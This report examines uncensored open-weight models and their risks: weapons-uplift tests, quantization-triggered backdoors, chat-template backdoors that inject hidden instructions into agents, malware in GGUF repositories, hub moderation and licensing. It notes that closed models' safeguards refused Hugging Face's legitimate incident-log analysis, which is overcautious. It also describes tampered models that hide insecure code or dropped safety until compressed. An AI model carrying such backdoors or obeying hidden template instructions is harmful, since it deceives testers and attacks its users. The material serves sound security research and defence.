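Tech Against Terrorism used software to search the web for the same request it gave a model and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Nine gave accurate information that someone could act on.

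Only two of the 27 models had been deliberately stripped of their safety training, so at least 13 of the 15 and at least seven of the nine still had whatever safeguards their developers had given them. Hadley's article gives no separate figure for the two stripped models. The test is evidence that language models can add to what a web search provides, but it doesn't show how much more an uncensored variant provides than the original model.

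Hadley argues that looking for a single decisive answer misses much of the danger. Over a long conversation, a model could correct small mistakes, overcome a person's hesitation and take a violent plan seriously. A model on private hardware would also leave no account or log for a provider to notice. The argument is plausible, but the pilot used single questions and did not test it.

Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The Combating Terrorism Center article does not say how many involved uncensored models, or whether the attackers could have managed without AI.

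As of early October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report* (cited in Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Lambert considers this an argument against banning open models. It is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time to discover and trace an intrusion. Fasano and colleagues expect malicious users to gain significantly from the model, and acknowledge that people defending their own systems can benefit from the same abilities.

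## Tampering with quantized files and the searches for it

Someone who publishes or converts a community-made variant can also target the people who run it, by hiding behaviour in its weights, adding instructions to its chat template or attaching malware to the file. Attackers have used templates and malware on Hugging Face. In experiments, researchers have deliberately hidden behaviour that appears only after a model is compressed, but none of the large searches looked for it.

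### Why testing the original does not clear the copy

Compression turns many different originals into the same copy. With a rounding step of 0.1, for example, 0.16 and 0.24 both become 0.2. A model has billions of weights, so an enormous number of possible originals share each compressed copy. Some of these originals may behave well at full precision even though the copy does not.

Quantization rounds a model's weights. A dishonest publisher can exploit this by training a model to misbehave and then retraining it to behave well, while keeping most weights within the range that rounds to the same values as before. The published model behaves well in tests, but quantizing it erases most of the retraining, and the misbehaviour returns.

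Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on simple rounding methods, for which a publisher can calculate each weight's range exactly. In llama.cpp's K formats, the scale depends on all the weights in a group, so changing one weight can alter how its neighbours round. Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that approximate ranges are enough. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with nine K formats, from Q2_K to Q6_K.

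The researchers trained separate models for three hidden behaviours: writing code with security flaws, refusing harmless requests, and mentioning McDonald's in as many answers as possible. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B when they designed the attack for Q4_K_M alone.

| Measure | Clean original (%) | Tampered model, full precision (%) | Its Q4_K_M copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no security flaw detected | 71.5 | 99.9 | 20.0 |
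| Harmless requests refused | 0.7 | 1.4 | 24.2 |
| Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.1 | 0.6 | 86.9 |

At full precision, the first tampered model wrote safer code than the clean original, so it would have scored better on a security test. General knowledge tests would not have raised suspicion either. On one, it scored 65.7 percent before compression and 64.6 percent afterwards, compared with 65.9 percent for the original.

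A publisher cannot know which compression level people will choose, so Egashira and colleagues also trained models to misbehave at all nine levels. The results varied more from level to level, with 24 to 86 percent of the compressed Llama model's answers mentioning McDonald's and 11 to 44 percent of its code passing the security check.

In another experiment, they hid a loss of safety training in four small instruction-tuned models. The table shows how often each model complied with jailbreak prompts.

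| Model | Clean original (%) | Tampered model, full precision (%) | Its Q4_K_M copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.0 | 4.3 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.7 | 14.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0 | 8.0 | 93.7 |

Ordinary rounding has a much smaller effect. In Kadadekar's tests of untampered models, Q4_K_M changed refusal rates by less than 3 points, so anyone who sent harmful requests to the compressed copy itself would notice the difference. But a refusal test would have missed both the insecure code and the advertising, because it only measures refusals.

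### Defences

Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before compression can disrupt the attack. The right amount depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B needed noise of about 0.0001 and began to lose ability at 0.001, while 0.001 worked best for Qwen2.5-3B. They found these values by trying several and had no way to predict them for a new model.

A later defence, *ReQOR* (2026), tries to repair the changes that compression causes inside a model, measuring them as the model answers harmless prompts. It assumes that the defender doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the model or what the hidden behaviour might be, which is realistic for someone downloading a stranger's file. A converter can also add random noise without knowing what to look for, but choosing the amount takes testing.

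### Dishonest publishers and dishonest converters

*Mind the Gap* models a dishonest publisher who knows how the compression software works but cannot change it. A third party later converts the model to GGUF and unknowingly distributes the harmful version.

The original publisher of a plain compressed copy of Llama is Meta, so this attack would require Meta to be dishonest or someone to have compromised its release. The attack is much more plausible for uncensored models and merges, which often come from little-known accounts. According to the 10a Labs census, about three quarters of the producers of uncensored models leave compression to others. A redistributor who handles thousands of models is unlikely to test each one before and after compression.

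A dishonest converter starts with a genuine model and can change anything in the file. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites an attack in which a compromised compression tool rounds selected weights in the wrong direction. It also presents an attack that works even when the publisher and converter are both honest. The attacker supplies only an adapter for a trustworthy model and doesn't need to know how the user will compress it.

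These attacks could do more damage when the model controls other software. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends the dishonest publisher's method to agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and take actions.

### Instructions in the chat template

A dishonest converter can tamper with a model more easily through its chat template than through its weights, because the template can add text that the user never sees. Even accidental template errors can change a model's answers. An attacker can write a template that adds instructions only when a message contains a particular phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, and a parentage test would detect nothing unusual because the weights are unchanged.

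Fogel (2025) demonstrated this for the company Pillar Security in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, using a copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The copy answered general questions as usual but added malicious code when asked for a web page. Fogel also found that Hugging Face's website showed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a harmful one in the Q4_K_M file, which more people are likely to download.

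Fogel reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it concerned how the website displays templates and was not a vulnerability. LM Studio's makers said users are responsible for choosing trustworthy models.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 18 models from seven families in four programs for running models. When the trigger phrase appeared, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent. A different template made the models include a link chosen by the attacker more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the phrase was absent.

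They also tested templates containing hidden instructions for agents to misuse their tools. On one set of tasks, the attack succeeded in 69 percent of cases with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, 61 percent with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and 19 percent with Qwen3-8B. When the phrase was absent, the rate never exceeded 0.8 percent. Models that follow instructions more reliably tended to be easier to exploit, since the hidden text reaches them as a system instruction.

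The template can also protect against misuse. When Fogel and colleagues put safety instructions in both the template and the system prompt, refusals of malicious prompts rose by an average of 12.5 percent, and the models still answered all the harmless ones.

### Searches for harmful templates

Hugging Face made the first large search in May 2024, after a researcher discovered that some templates could run code on the user's computer. Its *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) covered more than 116,000 GGUF models and found one dangerous template, the researcher's own demonstration. The flaw was in llama-cpp-python, a tool for using llama.cpp from Python. According to the security company JFrog, versions from 0.2.72 onwards no longer have it. The update does not stop templates that only add text for the model to read.

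In January 2026, Splunk, a maker of log-analysis software, searched for malicious templates in the metadata of GGUF models on Hugging Face, which then listed 156,838 such models. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* reports that removing duplicates and irrelevant entries left about 1,200 records, and further comparison left roughly 50 distinct templates worth reading. None was malicious. When the template in a file differed from the one shown in the repository, the reason was usually harmless, such as support for different software.

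This is good evidence that template tampering was not widespread, but it doesn't rule it out. Hodgkinson reports metadata from about 156,000 files, or roughly one per model, while Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April. Reading one file per repository would miss a harmful template hidden in another. Fogel and colleagues also counted 3,130 distinct templates, so Splunk probably reached its 50 by grouping similar ones or setting them aside. A harmful template may differ from a normal one by fewer than ten lines.

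The makers of c4nary, a free tool for checking GGUF files, reported that they searched 192,032 repositories and were able to analyse 137,698 templates. The tool flagged 28, of which 24 used the old code-execution flaw and four added instructions in response to a user's message. One of the four inserted a link and told the model not to reveal why. All 28 appeared to be tests or research demonstrations. This search, too, checked one representative file per repository.

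### Malware in five repositories

The first known attacks of this kind on Hugging Face came to light in late November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports on a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of these contained GGUF files. The scan found five malicious repositories, all advertising uncensored models, from two accounts.

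| Account | Repositories | Downloads by 27 November | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Windows malware inside the GGUF file, with a template that asks the user to start it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | Template that tells an AI agent to download and run a script |

Mir2k placed the malware after the model's weights, in a part of the file that llama.cpp and LM Studio never read, so the model ran normally. The malware could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and give the attacker control of the computer. The template made the model begin each answer with a command, and the malware ran only if the user copied and executed that command.

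The timdedid models needed an agent with permission to run commands. Their trigger was "What is", a phrase so common that nearly any user would have set it off. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Mir2k's more popular repository had a name beginning with "Huihui", like the models of the well-known producer huihui-ai. According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), the account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected to be released, such as Qwen4-27B. These would presumably have attracted people searching for the real models on release day.

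In the title of his report, Düzgün counts 2,428 downloads as more than 2,400 victims, though he acknowledges in the text that downloads are not people. Nobody knows how many computers the malware infected. The number is probably far smaller, because not everyone who downloaded a model would have run it and then executed the command. Copies of the Mir2k files downloaded before 26 November contained the malware but not the template that triggered it.

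By 28 November the five repositories had 2,807 downloads, according to Faisal, and Hugging Face had disabled them. The next day, Cornelißen found that Ollama's registry still offered a copy of one timdedid model, with 173 downloads.

### A fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026, an attacker impersonated a developer instead of altering a model file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which copied the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run an included script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

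The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two simple patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a file is safe, although many people treat it as good evidence.

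HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories from another account. Five of the repositories had "GGUF" in their names, including one labelled as a merge and one as uncensored. The malicious code was in a separate script, so someone who downloaded only a GGUF file and opened it in LM Studio would not have run the code.

### How common known cases are

Five malicious repositories among 226,310 with GGUF files is about one in 45,000. The rate is much higher among uncensored models. 10a Labs had counted 8,164 compressed copies of them by early March, and five out of that many would be about one in 1,600. The true rate is probably lower, because there must have been more copies by November.

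Uncensored models make sense as bait for attackers. Official developers rarely publish them, so people who want one are used to downloading from unfamiliar accounts. But five repositories from two accounts are too few to show a lasting pattern.

The rate also covers only what was online on a single day. Both accounts had published their models within the previous six days, so the same scan a week earlier would have found none of them. Hugging Face had removed other malicious repositories before the scan, including 13 on 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built those 13 and leaked its operator's passwords while testing them.

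### What the scans miss

None of the scans could have found the hidden behaviour shown in *Mind the Gap*. c4nary's makers say that their tool never reads the weights, and that a model with harmful behaviour trained into it has the same structure as a clean one. Hodgkinson excluded weights from the search. Düzgün's tool examines templates and unused parts of the file. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has published such a model.

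Finding a tampered file would require running each compressed model, preferably alongside its original, on a wide range of prompts. GGUF repositories hold 2.56 petabytes of weights, so this would be an enormous job. The tests could still miss a behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers.

The scans may also have missed harmful templates. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Düzgün's scan covered 572,184 templates, far fewer than the 1.8 million GGUF files that existed in April. The scan may have counted a template shared by several files only once, but it may also have skipped some files. An attacker who expects a scan can also disguise the trigger phrase or write the instructions in an unusual way.

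The hub's checks did not stop these files. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that a scanner checks every file each time someone uploads a change. Cornelißen, citing the same documentation, reports that the check covers only files under 2 GB, which would exclude a 4.9 GB copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with harmful templates as a test, and the scanners raised no warning. They look for malicious programs, and a template is ordinary text.

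### Checksums, signatures and converting a file oneself

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Two files with the same SHA-256 checksum, a widely used kind, are almost certainly identical. Cornelißen used one to show, without downloading the file on Ollama, that it was the malicious file from Hugging Face. A company can also record the checksum of a file it has tested and reject any later replacement. This helps only if the company has good reason to trust the first version. Mir2k's first uploads already contained malware, so a matching checksum would have shown only that the harmful file had not changed.

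A digital signature shows who approved a file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Hugging Face lets users sign the changes they make to a repository, but Fogel and colleagues note that GGUF files circulate without signatures or a record of how they were made. In a November talk listed by OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, two of these researchers called for a signature and checksum to be distributed with the chat template. They have proposed making templates a signable part of CycloneDX, a standard for listing software components.

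OpenAI's signature would have helped people recognize that Open-OSS was not OpenAI, if they had checked for it. A volunteer's signature on a GGUF file would confirm that the volunteer made it, but not that they converted the model honestly or that the original was safe. Signatures would help least with uncensored models from unknown accounts, since anyone can create a key and sign malware.

People who convert a model themselves do not have to trust someone else's conversion. Someone who downloads Llama from Meta's repository and compresses it with llama.cpp has to trust only Meta, llama.cpp's developers and the services that deliver their files. This also avoids a template altered by a third party, but it requires enough disk space for the uncompressed original.

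Quantizing a model oneself gives no protection against a dishonest publisher, so someone who quantizes an unknown producer's uncensored model still depends on that producer. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studies the case in which a user tests a model at full precision, finds nothing wrong and then quantizes it.

A file's template is easier to check than its weights, and Fogel and colleagues have released a tool that compares it with the developer's version. They warn that many differences are legitimate, because people often adapt templates for their own purposes. llama.cpp can also load a template from a separate file, so a cautious user can supply the developer's version instead of using the one inside the GGUF file.

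The most useful precaution against hidden behaviour in the weights is to test the quantized file that users will run, including on the tasks it will perform. Some developers, such as Qwen, publish their own GGUF files, so users can avoid third-party converters without converting the model themselves.

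## What hubs allow and remove

Hugging Face disabled the five malicious repositories within about two days of the scan that found them. The hub's rules plainly forbid files like these, which attack the people who run them. Uncensored models are a harder case because the rules that come closest to banning them depend on what a model is designed to do. Thousands remain on the hub, many with names that make clear how their makers changed them.

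### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas has recorded no change since it began monitoring the document.

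Removing refusals doesn't in itself breach the first clause because, as Stokel-Walker points out, someone who removes a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it for attacks. The second clause could apply more widely, since many abliterated models will write malware on request. But simple techniques also bypass the safeguards of some original models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, so a ban on every model that can produce malicious code would cover developers' releases too, and Hugging Face evidently doesn't interpret the clause that way.

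Another rule applies more directly to uncensored models. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this as a duty of Australian users. Removing a model's refusals increases this risk, but "appropriate" is vague, and Hugging Face is not known to have removed an uncensored language model under this rule.

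Producers have no guaranteed right to stay on Hugging Face. The company reserves the right to moderate content outside the listed categories, and its terms of service let it remove anything at its sole discretion, according to ConductAtlas.

For models that the community flags as high risk, Hugging Face has said it also considers showing them less in trending lists and feeds, asking the owner to make them private, gating them or disabling access. Visitors to a gated model must meet conditions before they can download its files. Users can propose the "not-for-all-audiences" warning for someone else's page, but it appears only if the owner accepts the edit. A gate or warning covers a single repository, so a compressed copy in another account may have neither.

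Much enforcement starts with a complaint. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a repository as an ethical or legal problem, which opens a public discussion on its page. Staff also act on private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, for example, no-mad told the owner of a hosted application that its gallery contained forbidden material. The owner could still edit the page, and no-mad offered to restore it once the material was removed or safeguards were added. Users who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

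Plain compressed copies and merges of ordinary models rarely raise these questions. Their makers are more likely to face a copyright complaint, which hubs handle through a separate procedure. If an uploader contests a takedown notice with a valid reply, the sender of the notice has 14 US business days to start legal action.

GitHub, which hosts Heretic and many of the programs that use uncensored models, has a more explicit rule for "dual-use" content, meaning material that can serve both attackers and defenders. It allows such content for research into malware and security flaws, and assumes that people publish it with good intentions. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict access to a particular item. GitHub's decision to restrict an item therefore depends on how people are using it, whereas Hugging Face's clause on unauthorized access requires a judgement about what the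 maker intended.

### Ollama's registry

10a Labs does not discuss the rules of Ollama's registry, but uncensored models are easy to find there, including Dolphin and huihui_ai's abliterated Command R7B. Removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't delete copies on Ollama, and a copy of a malicious timdedid model remained there.

### What Hugging Face has removed

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that a user called Audnai had marketed for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found similar models still on the hub in November.

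| Model | Publisher | How the publisher presented it | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Audnai | "Abliterated for offensive cyber" | Removed |
| GLM-5.3 | Audnai | Abliterated | Available to users who accept conditions |
| Kimi K3.1 | Audnai | Unrestricted | Available |
| GLM-5.3 | dealignai | "Built for offensive cybersecurity" | Available |
| CyberStrike-OffSec | huihui-ai | Abliterated, for offensive security | Available |
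| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | drowzeys | "Abliterated-Cybersecurity-Unleashed" | Available |

Hugging Face's treatment of Audnai's two GLM-5.3 models suggests that it may remove models marketed for attacks but allow gated models described only as abliterated. This cannot be the whole explanation, because dealignai's model was not removed, though its stated purpose is much the same as that of the model that was. Someone may have reported Audnai's model and not the others. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

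If the decision did depend on the description, makers have a reason to describe their models less frankly. Audnai could publish the same weights under a neutral name, and people choosing a model would know less about it.

A larger disappearance involved the redistributor Triangle104. 10a Labs had counted 936 compressed copies of uncensored models on the account, and later found that the profile and all its models were gone. 10a Labs gives no reason, and either Hugging Face or the owner may have removed the account, so the case is weak evidence that the hub acts against redistributors.

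Developers can also pressure producers directly. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the Heretic project received a legal notice from a representative of Meta in May 2026 and removed all its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controls. *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that the precise legal claims are not public. The removal did not cover Llama models that other people had altered with Heretic and published themselves.

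### Comparison with deepfake models

Unclear wording may explain some of the uneven treatment of cyber models, but Hugging Face does not fully enforce its clearer rules either. It bans non-consensual sexual content outright, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. But Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities.

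A European watchdog tested nine of Hugging Face's top image tools in 2026, and seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). It found moderation of any kind in only 3 percent of tools. A model's continued presence on Hugging Face is therefore poor evidence that the company has reviewed it and found that it complies with the policy.

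### Whether removal reduces availability

10a Labs claims that action against a producer does little, because other accounts have already copied the model. This is convincing for popular producers, since deleting huihui-ai's models would leave roughly 1,800 compressed copies in other accounts. But a hobbyist's single obscure model may have no other copy, and 10a Labs does not report how many models from the 3,471 producers had none.

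It also states that Triangle104's copies survive elsewhere, but gives no count. People normally make compressed copies from the full weights, not from other compressed copies, so the surviving copies are probably other accounts' conversions of the same models. Excluding Triangle104 lowers the average only from 2.35 copies per producer's model to 2.08. Some of the 936 could still have been the only compressed version of a model.

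The second claim is that redistributors are the "narrowest point" in the supply, because three accounts made about half of the copies. Removing all three would leave 3,959 copies, or 1.14 for each producer's model. The hub would have far fewer uncensored files that fit on a laptop, at least at first.

How long that lasted would depend on who took over the work. 10a Labs attributes the concentration to operational capacity, meaning automated systems, request pages and teams. None of this is exclusive to the three accounts, and compressing a small model takes little skill. Very large models need more disk space and computing time, and few people would bother to convert thousands of obscure ones. Removal would probably have its most lasting effect on very large or little-used models, because popular models of ordinary size would be easy to replace.

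No study has measured how quickly this happens. Researchers could do so with Triangle104's disappearance by checking which of the 936 copies had an equivalent at the time and which have gained one since.

Closing these accounts would also remove many ordinary models. RichardErkhov has published about 70 other models for every uncensored copy that 10a Labs counted. By the same count, at least about 2,500 of mradermacher's models were not uncensored. The next two accounts in 10a Labs' ranking are mlx-community, a group of about 4,000 members who convert models for Apple computers, and tensorblock, an automated service run by three people. Uncensored models make up less than half of mlx-community's output, by 10a Labs' estimate, and a small share of tensorblock's.

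A hub could avoid this by deleting only the uncensored copies, but it would first have to identify them. A hub that relied on keywords alone would delete many harmless models and miss uncensored copies with uninformative names. Testing each model would be more accurate but much more expensive.

Users of image models have responded to a ban by moving the models to another hub. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. Users had already begun organizing an archive on the chat service Discord. They downloaded the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face, which ended up with more than 5,000 of them, according to 404 Media. The archiving was easier because Civitai gave people a short period before the models disappeared, and it depended on another large hub accepting the files. If Hugging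 Face banned uncensored language models, smaller hubs could take them, though fewer people would come across them there. A third of the uncensored models in Lin and colleagues' study were already on at least one other hub.

The Heretic project is preparing for such a ban. After Meta's notice, it mirrored its code on Codeberg, a code-hosting service in Germany, and announced that it was working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any one provider. Removal may still reduce casual use, but it is unlikely to eliminate a model people want to keep.

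### Arguments over hosting uncensored models

The critics' best argument is that offering the finished models to everyone spares less determined people the effort of removing the safeguards. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that free distribution of these models is "a natural magnet for the bad guys", though he accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves.

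The strength of this argument depends on how much effort that is. According to WYSU, Heretic needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes, and Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice says a $400 laptop is enough. So for a small model, deleting the ready-made file would delay a moderately skilled person only briefly. Altering GLM-5.3 costs more and requires far more powerful hardware, so a finished version saves people more effort. Even a small obstacle could stop someone acting on impulse, but no one has measured how many people it would stop.

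George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, made a broader complaint at a conference in Barcelona in November 2026. Kurtz said open-weight models are now almost as good as the best closed ones, which makes that capability available to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Kurtz called abliterated models "certainly problematic", but much of the complaint applies to open weights in general. Taking down every abliterated GLM-5.3 would still leave Z.ai's original available, and its safeguards are easy to get around.

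In April 2026 NCITE, the counterterrorism research group, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. People can get these models from Hugging Face and GitHub, two of the best-known sites in the industry, but Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, described them afterwards as readily available "on kind of the black market".

Samuel Hunter of NCITE worries most about abliterated models encouraging their users. Hunter describes models that cheerfully praise a user's idea of building a bomb, and fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. Such a person may be less likely than a professional criminal to alter a model themselves, so removing ready-made versions could help more in such cases than against organized hackers. Hunter also sees a legitimate use for modified models in helping police simulate possible terrorist attacks.

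Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, Heretic's author, objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. Weidmann's main argument, made to WYSU, is that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". "Forever" is an exaggeration, but takedowns do have a weakness here. Governments, large companies and well-funded criminals can alter a model privately, so a hub's ban mostly affects people with less money and skill. Critics could answer that these are also the people a ban is most likely to stop from causing harm, and that the largest hub doesn't have to host every uncensored model to address Weidmann's concern.

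Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Abliteration is based on this finding. Asked about the models now on Hugging Face, Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn".

### Security staff who need answers

Hugging Face itself has had trouble with models that refuse requests. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of its infrastructure, and the company wanted to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the log to leading closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code.

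The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other organizations to choose and test a capable local model before they need one.

Hugging Face did not name the closed models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The attacker was a pair of OpenAI models. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organization, they were being tested for hacking ability with their refusals deliberately reduced. They therefore had weaker restrictions than the models the defenders first tried to use.

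The incident is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will handle hostile code. It is weaker evidence for hosting uncensored variants, because Hugging Face reports using GLM-5.2 and doesn't mention a version with its refusals removed. The company also says that the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that it has given the providers its feedback. Closed providers could solve part of the problem by giving verified security staff fewer restrictions, but that would not help a team that can't send stolen passwords to another company.

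Uncensored variants would be more useful to defenders where the original model refuses technical questions even when it runs locally. One example is the Gemma variant made for security testers. It kept most other refusals, so serving this group doesn't necessarily require a model that answers everything.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which decides what its hub allows and removes, for about $12.9 billion. Roughly $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention programme.

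In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that Hugging Face would stay open to the whole industry. He said developers could still choose their models, software, cloud services and chips, and would not need Nvidia's hardware to use the site. Hugging Face would also continue to support open-weight models "from every model builder".

These promises are more about competition than content. "Every model builder" could include huihui-ai and Audnai if read literally, but the announcement does not mention uncensored models or the content policy. Huang also wrote that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and its evaluation of models. Nvidia could therefore leave the rules on uncensored models as they are, or tighten them without clearly breaking these promises.

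Governments may influence the outcome. According to secwatch.observer's automated summary of Nvidia's securities filing, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), Nvidia added a warning to investors that government restrictions on open models could affect the platform. In October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt its rivals. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes questions about competition but none about which models the hub should host.

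The sale had not closed by 4 December 2026. Huang had left Nvidia's top job on 12 November and returned on 1 December, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the changes had not stopped the plan. The companies still expect to close the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

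## What licences and laws say about responsibility

Licences and laws, as well as Hugging Face's content policy, apply to the people who make, host and use variants. A single file can involve six parties. For example, Meta develops a Llama model, a producer abliterates it, a redistributor compresses the result, a hub hosts the file, a programmer builds a chatbot on it, and someone uses the chatbot. Current rules place most duties on the developer and very few on the producer or the redistributor, even though those two made the file that the user runs.

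### Licence terms

A licence is a developer's permission to copy and change the weights, subject to conditions. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, while many other developers use Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard licences for free software.

| | Llama 3.1 licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on how people use the model | Yes, in an acceptable use policy | None | None |
| What a variant's publisher must include | The licence, a notice and the words "Built with Llama" | The licence, existing notices and a note of which files changed | The licence and copyright notice |
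| Name of a new model made from it | Must begin with "Llama" | No rule | No rule |
| Very large companies | Need Meta's permission above 700 million monthly users | No rule | No rule |

Meta's restrictions apply to every modified version of Llama. Anyone who shares a compressed copy of an abliterated Llama has to include the licence, and whoever downloads it has to follow the acceptable use policy, which prohibits uses such as creating malware and planning violence. The policy for Llama 3.2 also prohibits deliberately removing safety measures, so an abliterated Llama 3.2 seems to break Meta's terms whatever anyone uses it for.

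Apache 2.0 and MIT contain no such rule. Alibaba published Qwen3-8B under Apache 2.0, so a producer may remove the model's refusals, sell the result and offer it under different terms, as long as the producer keeps the required notices.

Hobbyists often overlook even the simple conditions. If L3.1-70b-MeowMix descends from Llama 3.1, as its name suggests, the name itself breaks Meta's naming rule.

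When a variant breaks the terms, Meta can end the maker's licence, and the maker must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta can also send the hub a takedown notice or sue. But it first has to find the variant, which is hard when the variant's page lists the wrong licence or doesn't name the parent model. A copyright claim also depends on whether copyright protects weights, which is unsettled because a training program computes them. Other people's copies stay online until Meta acts against those too.

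All three licences disclaim the developer's liability. Meta's also requires licensees to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use of Llama. Such clauses can shift responsibility to people further downstream who accepted the licence, but they don't bind a victim who never agreed to it.

### The developer's duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act covers providers anywhere in the world, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative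 there.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models and people this covers. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. For many language models, the Commission accepts the estimate

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so *C* is about 7.2 × 10²³, seven times the threshold.

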